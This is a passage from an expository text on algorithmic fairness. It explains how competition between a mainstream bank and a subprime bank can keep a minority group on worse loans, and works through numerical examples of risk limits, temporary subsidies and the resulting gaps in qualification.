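### More than one institution

Competition can weaken a gap if rejected applicants get an independent second chance elsewhere, or if a rival institution notices that others have misjudged a group. It cannot do so if every institution holds the same correct belief about the group. Raab and Liu conjecture that adding several classifiers with different tasks would make lasting gaps easier to explain, because decisions in one area would create unequal conditions in another.

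*Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) proves that competition between a mainstream bank and a subprime bank, which charges a higher interest rate, can leave one group with worse loans indefinitely. Both banks know that the two groups are equally profitable on average. Each bank must keep the risk of a large loss below a fixed limit, and the mainstream bank wrongly believes that returns from the minority are too variable. It therefore never lends to the minority and never sees the repayments that would correct its belief. The subprime bank can tolerate more variation because its higher rate increases its gains.

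To see how the limit works, consider one group by itself. Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn 1 from lending to it and must keep the chance of losing more than 4 below 5%. With normally distributed returns, it can lend only if it believes their standard deviation is at most

(1 + 4) / 1.645 = 3.04.

If the true figure is 2 but the bank believes it is 6, the bank will not lend. A subsidy of about 4.9 would bring the risk within the limit. Under the paper's learning rule, about five periods of lending would typically correct the belief enough for the subsidy to end. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the subsidy is always needed for only a finite time, after which competition removes the subprime bank's premium.

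The trap requires each bank to keep its repayment records private. If the subprime bank shared them, the mainstream bank could learn that the minority was safe without lending to it first. A third bank that offered a low rate and correctly believed the minority was safe could also take the minority's business. So the result depends more on there being only two lenders, one of them badly informed, than on competition itself.

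Borrowers in Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model cannot change their qualifications, so the gap it produces is in the price of credit. The 10%/70% example suggests how this could become a gap in qualification. Suppose both groups are at 70%, but the minority can get only expensive loans, worth 0.75 to a borrower instead of 1. Even if the subprime bank uses the same threshold, the minority's incentive falls from 0.64 to 0.48, just below the 0.5 that the middle 60% need, and its qualification rate drops to 10%. If a subsidy later brings back the cheaper loans but lenders set separate thresholds, the incentive rises only to 0.44, so the minority stays at 10% despite having access to the same loans as everyone else.
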